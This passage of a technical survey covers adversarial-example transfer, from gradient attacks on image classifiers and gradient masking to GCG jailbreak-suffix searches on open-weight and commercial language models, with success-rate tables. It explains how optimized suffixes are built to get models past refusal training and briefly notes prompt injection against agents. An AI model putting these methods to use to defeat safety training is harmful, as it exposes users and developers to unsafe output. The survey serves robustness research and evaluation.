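*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) treats surrogates and targets as samples from two different populations of models. Its guarantee depends on how well the attack works on the surrogates, how sharply that success changes when the input changes slightly, and how differently the two populations respond to attacks. It also includes a constant and an allowance for the limited number of surrogates. An attacker can improve success on the surrogates by ordinary optimization, and can make it less sensitive to small input changes by looking for a flat region, where nearby inputs work equally well. Experiments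 have not settled whether flatness helps, and *RobustBlack* (2024) describes the results as conflicting. The difference between the populations is harder to address, because an attacker who has only surrogates cannot measure it.

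## Experiments on image classifiers

Image classifiers are convenient for testing these arguments. An experimenter can train several networks on the same pictures, keep all their parameters, and run one attack both directly and by transfer. Scoring is simple because a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Most of the experiments use a search procedure called projected gradient descent.

### Projected gradient descent

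The one-step recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the gradient at the original image and moves every pixel by the full allowance at once. The gradient changes along the way, so a long step can end somewhere poor. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many short steps and recalculated the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

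Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ sets any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the cap $\epsilon$ is 8 and each step is 2. The pixel must stay between 92 and 108, and the attacker picks a random starting value in that range, say 103. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, the next values are 105, 107 and then 108, because the projection brings 109 back to 108. The other pixels have also changed by then, so the gradient at this pixel may have changed sign. If it has, the next step takes the pixel back to 106. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker stops, or restarts from another random point and keeps the best of several runs. To force a chosen wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the right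 one.

Mądry and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images to test how much the starting point affects the outcome. The searches ended at many separate peaks of the loss surface, which lay far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. A rare and much higher peak could still exist, but the experiment suggests that a white-box success rate on images is usually close to the best that gradients can achieve.

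A transferred attack runs the same loop with the surrogate's gradient in the formula. The target plays no part until the search is over and the attacker submits the finished image. An attacker with several surrogates can run an ensemble attack, which looks for one image that fools them all. For a chosen label $y^*$ and $k$ surrogates, the search minimizes

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, p_i(y^{*} \mid x')$$

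where $p_i$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ assigns to the chosen label and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. An image that fools several models should depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

### The discovery of transfer

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could fool a trained network, and that the altered image would usually fool other networks too. They called this cross-generalization, according to *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They tested it between different networks trained on the same data, and between networks trained on separate halves of the data. The result on separate data was more surprising, because networks with no training images in common could not make the same mistakes by memorizing the same examples. All of this work used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images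 of handwritten digits.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether transfer was limited to neural networks. They compared five kinds of classifier on MNIST: deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees, and nearest neighbours, which labels an image by its closest matches in the training set. They trained five models of each kind, each on a separate set of 10,000 images, then attacked each model and tested the altered images on the other four of its kind. More than 94% of the attacks transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% between deep networks. Attacks transferred less often between models of the other three kinds, but some succeeded for each kind.

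Attacks also transferred between different kinds of model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial images computed on a logistic regression model, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. Deep networks were the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the kind of model used to compute the images. A majority vote of all five classifiers still misclassified 44.14% of the images computed on the logistic regression model.

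The transfer rates are not all comparable. Papernot and colleagues matched the total size of the changes across most attacks, but their method for decision trees altered the image only about a tenth as much, which would reduce transfer from trees to other models. They also attacked the deep network with the one-step method, which is weak by later standards. The experiment still establishes that transfer doesn't require a shared design or even a neural network.

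The survey *Adversarial Examples* ranks three kinds of transfer from easy to hard: between copies of one design trained on different data, between designs trained for the same task, and between networks trained for different tasks. On larger images the order is less reliable. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked five ImageNet classifiers. Adversarial images computed on VGG-16 reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 17%, slightly below the 18% and 21% from images computed on its close relatives ResNet-152 and ResNet-101.

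### Any error or a chosen label

Their main finding concerned the attacker's goal. They took 100 photographs that all five models classified correctly and, for each one, picked a wrong label far in meaning from the correct one. They then ran attacks aimed at either any error or the chosen label, using the same optimizer and an average change of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Attacks aimed at any error and attacks aimed at a chosen label both always succeeded on the model they were computed on. On the other models, the any-error attacks succeeded 61% to 95% of the time, but the chosen-label attacks succeeded only 0% to 4% of the time. The transfer gap was therefore 5 to 39 percentage points for any error and 96 to 100 points for a chosen label. Larger changes to the image did not help. Even when Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chosen label was among a model's top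 five guesses, the highest success rate was 10%.

An any-error attack only has to push the image out of the region where the model gives the right answer, and these regions had similar boundaries in all five models. A chosen-label attack has to reach one particular region out of 999 wrong ones, and the locations of those regions differed much more between models. For one photograph, the team mapped the labels on a flat slice through the space of images, along the gradient of VGG-16 and a random direction. Close to the original, the first wrong label was "orange" in all three ResNet models, but their labels differed further out. No model assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels across the slice.

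Using an ensemble of models partly solved the problem. The team computed each attack on four models at once and tested it on the fifth. Any-error attacks then succeeded at least 94% of the time on the model left out, with a smaller average change of about 17. Attacks aimed at a chosen label produced it on 11% of the images when GoogLeNet was left out, 24% for VGG-16 and 38% to 46% for the three ResNets. The ResNets' rates may be higher partly because the ensemble always included the other two ResNets. The chosen-label attacks also made larger changes to the images, about 30 on average, so the improvement over single surrogates is not purely an effect of the ensemble, although larger changes alone had not helped before. Even on the models used to compute them, these attacks succeeded only 63% to 99% of the time, because the search improves the combined probability and can make little progress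 on one model.

### The same attack run both ways

Liu and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, on which white-box attacks nearly always succeed. Mądry and colleagues supplied paired results for networks that resist attack. Their defence was adversarial training in the form of a contest between two optimizations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in A} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

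Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum by searching for the most damaging permitted change to each training image. Ordinary training then adjusts the parameters to classify the altered image correctly. The results below show the accuracy under attack of the CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with a cap of 8. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%.

| Attack | Computed on the target itself | Computed on a copy trained the same way | Computed on a copy without adversarial training |
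|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| A different loss function, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | not tested |

The network already misclassified 12.7% of the images, so the fairest measure is how much accuracy each attack removed. With seven steps of projected gradient descent, the white-box attack removed 37.3 percentage points and the transferred attack removed 23.1, a transfer ratio of 0.62. With the other loss function, the white-box attack removed 40.5 points but the transferred attack removed only 8.6, a ratio of 0.21. The two models were the same in both cases, so the transfer ratio depends on the attack as well as on the models. An evaluator who tried only the second attack would have badly underestimated how well the copy works as a surrogate.

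The last column shows that the choice of surrogate matters. Attacks computed on the copy without adversarial training lowered accuracy by less than two points, even though that copy had the same architecture as the defended network. Anyone who tested the defended network only with those attacks would have thought it almost invulnerable.

On MNIST, the defended network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest white-box search, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. It kept 95.7% against images made by running the same search on a separately trained copy. A quicker white-box search, with 40 steps and one start, left accuracy at 93.2%. Relying on the quicker search alone would have missed more than a third of the accuracy loss from the full search and made the transferred attack look stronger by comparison.

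### Gradient masking

In all these pairs, the white-box attack did more damage than the transferred one, as expected. The order can reverse when a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classification. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a white-box search can't use it to find an attack. The picture may still be close to the boundary between two labels. A surrogate trained without the rounding has a boundary in roughly the same place and a gradient that points towards it, so an attack computed on the surrogate can succeed where the white-box attack failed.

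This is gradient masking, and developers can produce it unintentionally. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. When the training used changes of size 0.15, examples from a substitute model still fooled the defended network up to 71.25% of the time. When it used changes of 0.3, the transferred attack stopped working. However, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step changes had no robustness to projected gradient descent. One-step attacks produce such a narrow set of examples that a network can learn to recognize them while remaining vulnerable to others. The 2016 paper was therefore too generous when it took the failed transfer as a sign that the larger changes gave real protection.

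In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues identified why training on one-step adversarial examples was failing. As *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (2018) explains their result, a network that trains on its own one-step examples can lower its training loss in two ways. It can move its decision boundary away from the images, as intended, or distort its gradient so that the one-step method produces weak examples. Networks tended to do the latter. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues instead took the training examples from other, already trained networks, whose gradients the new network could not influence. The new network then resisted attacks from another model that had not been used in training.

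*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) states that this remedy largely overcomes gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues point out that projected gradient descent still reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks when the attacker has the parameters. Both can be true, because a network whose gradients accurately show how the loss changes can still have decision boundaries close to its inputs. The method was designed to resist transferred attacks, which is a weaker property than resisting all attacks.

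Gradient masking turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and seven of them relied on masked gradients, according to *MUTEN* (2021). The first paper also listed five warning signs of masking, which later researchers routinely checked for. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checked its own defence for them, with the results below.

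| Warning sign | Result for the defended network |
|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many steps | Accuracy 76.81% after one step, 44.83% after 40 |
| A transferred attack does more damage than a white-box one | Accuracy 70.13% under transfer, 44.83% under the white-box attack |
| An attack with no effective limit still fails on some images | Accuracy 0% |
| Random changes succeed where the search failed | No success in 100,000 random changes per image |
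| A larger permitted change does not raise success | Accuracy 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at caps of 8, 16, 32 and 64 |

Every sign except the attack with no effective limit compares two searches, one of which should do at least as well as the other. The best white-box attack can never do worse than a transferred one, so if the transferred attack succeeds more often, the white-box search missed attacks that work. The evaluator then has to repair the white-box attack before drawing any conclusion about the model. As one repair, *MUTEN* proposes making several copies of the target, adding random noise to their weights, and averaging the attacks computed on the copies and the original. The copies can have useful gradients where the original does not.

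A clean result on all five checks does not prove that the white-box attack found every adversarial example. For the network in the table, a stronger white-box attack lowered the accuracy from 44.83% to 39.43%, so the 40-step search had missed adversarial examples for about one image in twenty. The transfer check also depends on the quality of the surrogate, because attacks transferred from a very poor surrogate would be less successful than almost any white-box attack, even a broken one.

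Evaluators also need the white-box attack, because some defences stop little besides transferred attacks. The defence that won the 2017 competition did well against attackers who did not know about it, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* notes that defences of its class had failed against attackers who knew about them. A sound evaluation runs both attacks and counts an image as vulnerable if either succeeds. If a white-box search fools the network on 50 of 100 images, and a transferred attack fools it on 30, including 10 on which the white-box search failed, the network is vulnerable on at least 60.

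### Attacks at the input and at inner layers

Gupta and colleagues used image classifiers to test their mathematical argument that attacks on activations should not transfer between models with different internal coordinates. They trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 until each was about 95% accurate. The networks differed only in the random seed, so differences in architecture, training data or size could not explain any failure to transfer.

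Each attack used 20 images from one class and searched for a single change that would make the network assign all 20 to one chosen wrong class. One version added the change to the pixels. The other added it to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, and the remaining layers then processed the result. The experiments were repeated with different caps on the size of the change and with attacks computed on one, three, five or seven networks at once.

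Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the source networks they were computed on, or slightly less well. Changes to the activations worked on the source networks but hardly at all on the others, although attacks on layer 1 occasionally transferred in part, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that depth. Raising the cap made the inner-layer attacks stronger on the source networks without improving transfer.

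This is good evidence that the layer matters, since the design holds so much else constant. However, it covers only one pair of classes, and the caps were generous. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest cap of 0.25 would be about 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, enough to add visible traces of the chosen class to the picture. That would help explain why a chosen label transferred so easily here and so poorly in the ImageNet experiments. Gupta and colleagues also added the activation changes to the other networks without translating them, so the experiment does not show whether a learned map between the networks would have made the attack work.

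The number of networks in the ensemble made no visible difference, which seems to contradict the ImageNet results, but the situations were different. Pixel attacks from a single ResNet18 already transferred well, so an ensemble could improve them only a little. At the inner layers, there is no particular reason to expect an attack fitted to seven unrelated sets of coordinates to work on an eighth.

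### Medical images

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of seven attacks on seven models. Four of the models were convolutional networks and three were transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another. The images came from four medical collections of tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. The comparison used five caps from 2 to 32 and covered 3,500 combinations. Iterative attacks succeeded at least 97.7% of the time on the model they were computed on and about 81% of the time on other models of the same family. The success rate of an ensemble attack fell only from 93.4% to 92.3%.

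The study's design weakens its evidence that transferred attacks succeed almost as often as white-box attacks and that ensembles close most of the gap. Curl and colleagues used models trained on ImageNet, whose labels are things like dog breeds and vehicles, and did not train them further on the medical images. They also counted every image misclassified after the attack as a success, which probably included many that the model would have got wrong anyway.

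Counting images that the models already got wrong can change the comparison a lot. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the models got 75% of the images wrong with no attack, and that these stayed wrong afterwards. Measured rates of 97.7% for the white-box attack and 81% for the transferred attack would then mean that the attacks changed the outcome on 91% and 24% of the remaining images, respectively. The transfer ratio would be 0.26, compared with 0.83 from the published figures.

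Transferred success changed little as the cap on the size of the change increased sixteenfold, staying between 75.5% and 79.0% on the convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on the transformers. Curl and colleagues conclude that success is largely independent of the size of the change. But a high error rate before any attack would produce the same pattern, which is also on the list of warning signs for gradient masking.

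The ensemble attack combined the gradients of all the models in a family and was then tested on models from that same family, so the supposedly unseen target's gradients had apparently been used to compute the attack. Both figures would then be in effect white-box rates, which is a simpler explanation for the one-point gap between them. In the ImageNet experiments, which did leave the target out, ensembles helped a great deal, but a wide gap remained for attacks aimed at a chosen label.

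### Defended classifiers and purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, excluded existing errors by testing only on images that every system in the comparison already classified correctly, generally 500. In their first tests, on ordinary networks, projected gradient descent with perturbations capped at 16 fooled the ResNet-50 it was computed on every time, but fooled three newer designs only 6.2% of the time on average. It never made another network output a label the attacker had chosen.

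These rates are far below the 61% to 95% that Liu and colleagues found for any error in 2016. The targets were newer, and the changes were smaller, since no pixel could move by more than 16, while the changes in 2016 averaged 23. Wang and colleagues argue that even a cap of 16 is too loose, because a change of that size may damage the picture itself and cause errors in models that share no weakness. An attack designed for transfer reached 71.9% at a cap of 16 and 14.3% at a cap of 4. The attack method also matters, since plain projected gradient descent reached only 6.2% at a cap of 16.

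The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the choice of attack. When the surrogate was an adversarially trained network, plain projected gradient descent with a cap of 16 fooled the ordinary networks between 68.0% and 95.6% of the time, possibly because such a surrogate is insensitive to most of the fine patterns peculiar to one network, so an attack on it has to disturb features that other networks also use. The advantage mostly disappeared with the stricter cap of 4. Even between two ResNet-50s, attacks transferred from the defended network to the ordinary one only 5.6% of the time, and in the other direction 0.4% of the time.

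Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in transfer from one defended system to another. Among four adversarially trained classifiers of different designs, at a cap of 4, white-box success ranged from 14.2% to 42.0% and transferred success from 1.4% to 13.6%. Dividing each transferred rate by the white-box rate on the same target gives ratios between 0.10 and 0.32. The defended networks therefore share weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues infer that breaching one defence may expose its whole family. For classifiers, that risk concerns future attacks more than present ones, since even the best surrogate reached only about a third of the white-box rate. The lowest figures also rest on very few images, as 1.4% of 500 is only seven.

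The case is stronger for purifiers, which clean up an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Wang and colleagues placed eight different purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50. Projected gradient descent computed on the classifier alone fooled these systems 16.5% of the time on average. When they ran the search through a ninth purifier together with the classifier, the resulting images fooled the eight systems 79.5% of the time. (The study's own averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, include the classifier with no purifier.)

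A transferred attack again beat one that used the target's own gradients, again because the gradient-based test was weak. That test used gradients from the classifier alone and ignored the purifier, so the 16.5% figure applies to an attacker who does not know that the defence exists. The 79.5% figure assumes that the attacker has the right classifier, because the surrogate and the targets contained the same one. An attacker who had to guess the classifier as well would presumably do worse. Several of the purifiers are impossible to differentiate directly or would take too much computation, and without a full white-box attack on them, the size of the transfer gap is unknown.

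A different approach is to train the surrogate on the target's answers, as in *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026). The attacker asks the target to label 300 images close to the one under attack, trains a small surrogate to reproduce the labels, and attacks the surrogate. If the resulting image does not fool the target, the attacker adds it to the training set with the target's label, shrinks the search region around it, and repeats. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that this yields a working adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, provided that the surrogate meets certain conditions. The guarantee depends heavily on these conditions, and at least one must fail if the target is robust around an image, because no adversarial example exists there. Because the method queries the target throughout, it falls between a transferred attack and a query-only one.

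### From image classifiers to language models

Results on small images have not always held for larger ones. The ImageNet models, for example, had gradients nearly perpendicular to one another. Language models differ even more from small-image classifiers. Networks in a CIFAR-10 experiment usually learn the same ten labels from the same pictures, but separately developed language models differ in training text, tokenization and refusal training, which could make transfer between them harder than the classifier results suggest.

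White-box results are also less reliable for text. On images, projected gradient descent reaches about the same loss from thousands of random starts, which gives some assurance that the search has come close to the highest loss an attack could reach. The failures that Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 showed that searches over tokens offer no such assurance. A small transfer gap between two language models may therefore reflect a weak search on the target, whereas the same gap between two image classifiers would be good evidence of shared weaknesses.

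It is also unclear which of the classifier results a jailbreak should resemble. If any reply other than a refusal counts as success, a jailbreak is like an any-error attack, which transfers well. If success requires a specific and useful answer, it is closer to a chosen-label attack, which almost never transferred from a single surrogate in the ImageNet experiments. Image benchmarks are not enough to answer this question, because a classifier has a fixed list of labels, while a language model can comply with a request in countless ways.

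## Experiments with jailbreak suffixes on open-weight language models

Researchers can run the same paired experiments on open-weight language models as on image classifiers, because the models' developers publish the parameters. Most of the language-model experiments use a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) or a variation on it. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

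### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The search tries to lower a loss, which Zou and colleagues compute only on the beginning of the reply because a full reply could take many forms. To get a pancake recipe out of the museum chatbot described earlier, the attacker might choose the target phrase "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes" and expect a model that begins this way to continue with the recipe. The target phrase repeats the request because a search that targeted only "Sure" might find a suffix that changes the subject, and the chatbot would then agree to something else.

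Write $q$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ for the tokens of the target phrase. The loss is

$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(a_i \mid q, s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

It approaches zero as the model becomes certain to begin its reply with exactly this phrase. GCG starts from a placeholder suffix of 20 tokens and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position in the suffix.
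2. For each position, list the 256 replacement tokens that should lower the loss most, according to the gradient.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from these lists.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered suffixes, measure the loss of each one exactly, and continue from the suffix with the lowest loss.

The prediction in the second operation treats the loss as a straight line. If $e_u$ is a vector with a one in the place of token $u$ and zeros elsewhere, then replacing $u$ with $v$ should change the loss by about

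$$(e_v - e_u) \cdot \nabla_{e_u} L$$

The gradient estimate can be far off for a whole-token swap, so GCG uses the exact loss to choose between the candidates. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single swaps. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120 and tests a tenth of them. A run of 500 steps tests 256,000 suffixes.

To find a universal suffix, meant to work on many requests, the search adds up the losses and gradients for several requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. The search can also add up losses from several models, which makes the result an ensemble attack. The gradients are simple to combine if the models share a vocabulary, since each gradient entry then refers to the same token in every model.

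### White-box and transferred rates in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their own collection of harmful requests. The white-box rates below come from universal suffixes optimized on 25 requests and tested on 100 others. The transferred rates come from testing 388 other requests on commercial models that were current in 2023. In the last column, a request counts as answered if any of three suffixes worked, or if a fourth made by joining them did.

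| Target | Suffix computed on | No suffix | One suffix | Any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | The target | – | 98% | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | The target | – | 84% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
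| PaLM 2 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The table doesn't show a transfer gap, because nobody outside the companies could run a white-box attack on the commercial models. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models might be more vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. They also sampled eight PaLM 2 replies per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any one of them was a success, which raised the PaLM 2 figures.

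The white-box results depended heavily on the quality of the search. An older method, AutoPrompt, differs from GCG mainly in that it chooses one position in advance at each step and tests swaps only there. It matched GCG on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2, where GCG reached 84%. GCG also did worse on Llama 2 when it optimized a separate suffix for each request (56%) than when it optimized one suffix for 25 requests (88% on those same 25). The two tests used different sets of requests, but the best suffix for a single request can never be worse than a universal one, so the separate searches very probably missed suffixes that worked.

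More optimization did not always improve transfer. In a run on four surrogates, transferred success rose during the first half of the search as the loss fell, then declined in the second half even though the loss kept falling slowly. Zou and colleagues saw this decline as a sign of overfitting to the surrogates, which matches the earlier argument that a search can settle in an optimum specific to one model.

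### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim of universal transfer on 13 open models. Six of them (two Gemma, two Llama 2 and two Starling models) had undergone preference training for safety, which teaches a model from comparisons between better and worse replies. The other seven had learned from example conversations, without preference training for safety.

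The surrogates were three sets that Zou and colleagues had used: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and both Vicunas with two sizes of Guanaco. Meade and colleagues optimized three suffixes on each set and measured only what the suffix added:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(0,\; \text{rate with the suffix} - \text{rate without it})$$

The subtraction matters for weakly trained models. Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of the AdvBench requests without a suffix, so a suffix with no effect would have appeared to succeed 32% of the time.

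The mean increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-β. Because the formula turns negative values into zeros, a mean of zero implies that no suffix raised the rate on those models. This test used the same 25 requests as the optimization, so unfamiliar requests cannot explain the failure. With only 25 requests, though, a suffix that works on 5% of requests would fail on all of them more than a quarter of the time. Some suffixes did transfer to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference training, but the suffixes mostly failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had none either.

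Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the earlier work, including the transfer to GPT-3.5 and the white-box success rate on Vicuna, but they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for preference-trained models, not that such suffixes are impossible. They studied no other attack.

They also optimized suffixes directly on the six preference-trained models. Suffixes did not transfer between Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B in either direction, and many failed even on the models used to compute them. On Llama2-13B, the mean white-box increase was 4 percentage points. Two of the three suffixes had no effect after as much as 24 hours of optimization, so the third must have worked on just three of the 25 requests. When they optimized suffixes on both Llama 2 models together, two of the three failed on both.

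A transferred rate of zero can therefore occur with a very small transfer gap. On Llama2-13B the measured gap was at most 4 points, because the white-box attack rarely worked. Someone who saw only the transferred rate could wrongly conclude that the target was vulnerable and the surrogates were useless stand-ins for it. It would be just as wrong to conclude that the target was safe, because GCG had often missed working suffixes on Llama 2.

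Two models that refuse ordinary unsafe requests at similar rates can differ greatly in how well they resist optimized suffixes. In a further experiment, Meade and colleagues trained a base model to imitate Llama2-7B-Chat's replies. On five sets of unsafe requests, the copy gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time on average, almost as rarely as the original. But GCG found effective suffixes for the copy within its first few steps, while the original remained hard to attack.

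### How the target phrase limits transfer

The loss may steer the search away from suffixes that transfer. Suppose a suffix makes the museum chatbot begin its reply with "To make pancakes, you will need". The attack has worked, but GCG assigns the suffix a high loss because the reply does not begin with the target phrase. The search keeps changing tokens until this model is likely to begin with that exact phrase, but another model may tend to use different wording.

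Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, call this demand the response pattern constraint. They also describe a token tail constraint, which concerns the end of the target phrase and not the end of the suffix. Llama 3, for example, prefers to put its first heading in bold after a blank line, while Llama 2 writes it plainly. A target phrase that includes the heading penalizes a harmless difference in layout. If only the first $m$ tokens of the target phrase matter, the loss splits into a useful part and a tail:

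$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid \cdot) \;-\; \sum_{i=m+1}^{k} \log p(a_i \mid \cdot)$$

Yang and colleagues scored only the first two tokens of the target response. To remove the response pattern constraint, they specified the desired opening in the prompt, so a compliant model would use it. They also placed the optimized tokens before the request, and in that position scoring two tokens was enough for the search to work.

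With Llama-3-8B as the surrogate, removing both constraints raised the average transferred success rate on seven targets (five open models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) from 18.4% to 50.3%. Removing only the response pattern constraint gave 44.8%, while removing only the tail constraint gave 14.1%, so most of the improvement came from stating the response's opening in the prompt. Some of it may be due to that instruction rather than the optimized tokens. Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that just asking GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable phrase raised the attack's success rate from 8.0% to 13.1%.

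The white-box rate on Llama 3 also rose, from 31.5% to 85.2%. The standard deviation across three runs fell from 27.6 points under the old loss to 0.3 under the new one. Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment with Llama 2 as the surrogate, so their results give a paired comparison for both models, with the same judge and the same 200 test requests.

| Target | Surrogate | Loss | White-box | Transferred | Gap | Ratio |
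|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Original | 50.8% | 2.2% | 48.6 points | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Relaxed | 77.8% | 21.0% | 56.8 points | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Original | 31.5% | 2.5% | 29.0 points | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Relaxed | 85.2% | 5.2% | 80.0 points | 0.06 |

Relaxing the loss improved transfer in both directions, but it raised white-box success by more percentage points, so both gaps between white-box and transferred success widened. The gap on Llama 3 almost tripled. The large gains in transfer were on less resistant targets such as Vicuna, where success rose from 17.8% to 88.2%, and Qwen2, where it rose from 31.5% to 87.5%. The earlier transferred rates had greatly understated how vulnerable those models were to attacks developed on a single surrogate.

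### A broader search with the same number of steps

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) split GCG's usual 500 steps across several runs. Their method makes ten short runs of 30 steps, picks the four most promising suffixes and continues each for 50 steps. When choosing suffixes, it gives extra weight to the requests with the highest loss, because the average loss can fall through further gains on requests that the suffix has already unlocked.

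The success rate of white-box attacks on Llama-2-7B rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. The model had not changed, so the lower figure reflected the limits of the search as much as the model's resistance. The average success rate of transferred attacks on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. On Gemma-7B, the rate rose only from 5.8% to 7.2%, though a version that combined the broader search with the relaxed loss reached 23.5%.

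Ordinary GCG transferred far better for Xiao and colleagues than for Yang and colleagues. With Llama 2 as the surrogate, Xiao's team reports attack success rates of 72.2% on Qwen2 and 73.8% on Vicuna, while Yang's reports 25.3% and 18.7%. Both teams used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own trained classifier for judging responses. They differed in suffix length (20 tokens against 100) and probably in prompt format. It is unclear which difference was responsible, but GCG results from different papers are evidently not directly comparable.

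### Five models attacked in every combination

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) has the cleanest paired results. It computed GCG attacks on each of five chat models and tried them on all five, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. It tested each optimized string once after the request and once before it, so each string had two tries. The transferred rate below is the highest achieved by attacks computed on any one of the other four models.

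| Target | White-box, one try | Transferred, one try | White-box, two tries | Transferred, two tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 4% | 46% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 44% | 94% | 59% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 25% | 97% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 11% | 20% | 12% | 27% |

The gap between the white-box and transferred attacks is about 40 points on both Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, where the white-box attack was strong enough to make the gap meaningful. On Vicuna, a second placement cut the gap from 66 points to 24, because the transferred attack nearly tripled its successes while the white-box attack had little room to improve.

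On DeepSeek the gap is negative, meaning the transferred attack did better than the white-box one. Picking the best of four surrogates after seeing the results favors the transferred attack, but with two tries both the Qwen2.5 and the Llama 2 suffixes did at least twice as well as DeepSeek's own. As with image classifiers, the most likely explanation is that the search on the target worked poorly. If so, the 11% is a loose lower bound on DeepSeek's vulnerability.

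Llama 2 was the best surrogate for several targets, and it resisted every other model's suffixes when it was the target. Ball and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, with suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferring better to the less strictly trained Qwen than the reverse. A suffix that overcomes strong refusal training may more easily overcome weaker training, but this does not explain why Llama 2's suffixes worked on only 4% of requests to Qwen2.5.

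Models from the same family do not always share weaknesses. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) applied GCG to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In cases where the attack had worked on the small model Qwen3-4B, it succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models and mostly failed on models outside the family. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between a model and a version of it with a small set of added weights. Those weights were designed to disrupt suffix searches, so ordinary fine-tuning may reduce transfer much less.

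### Exponentiated gradient descent

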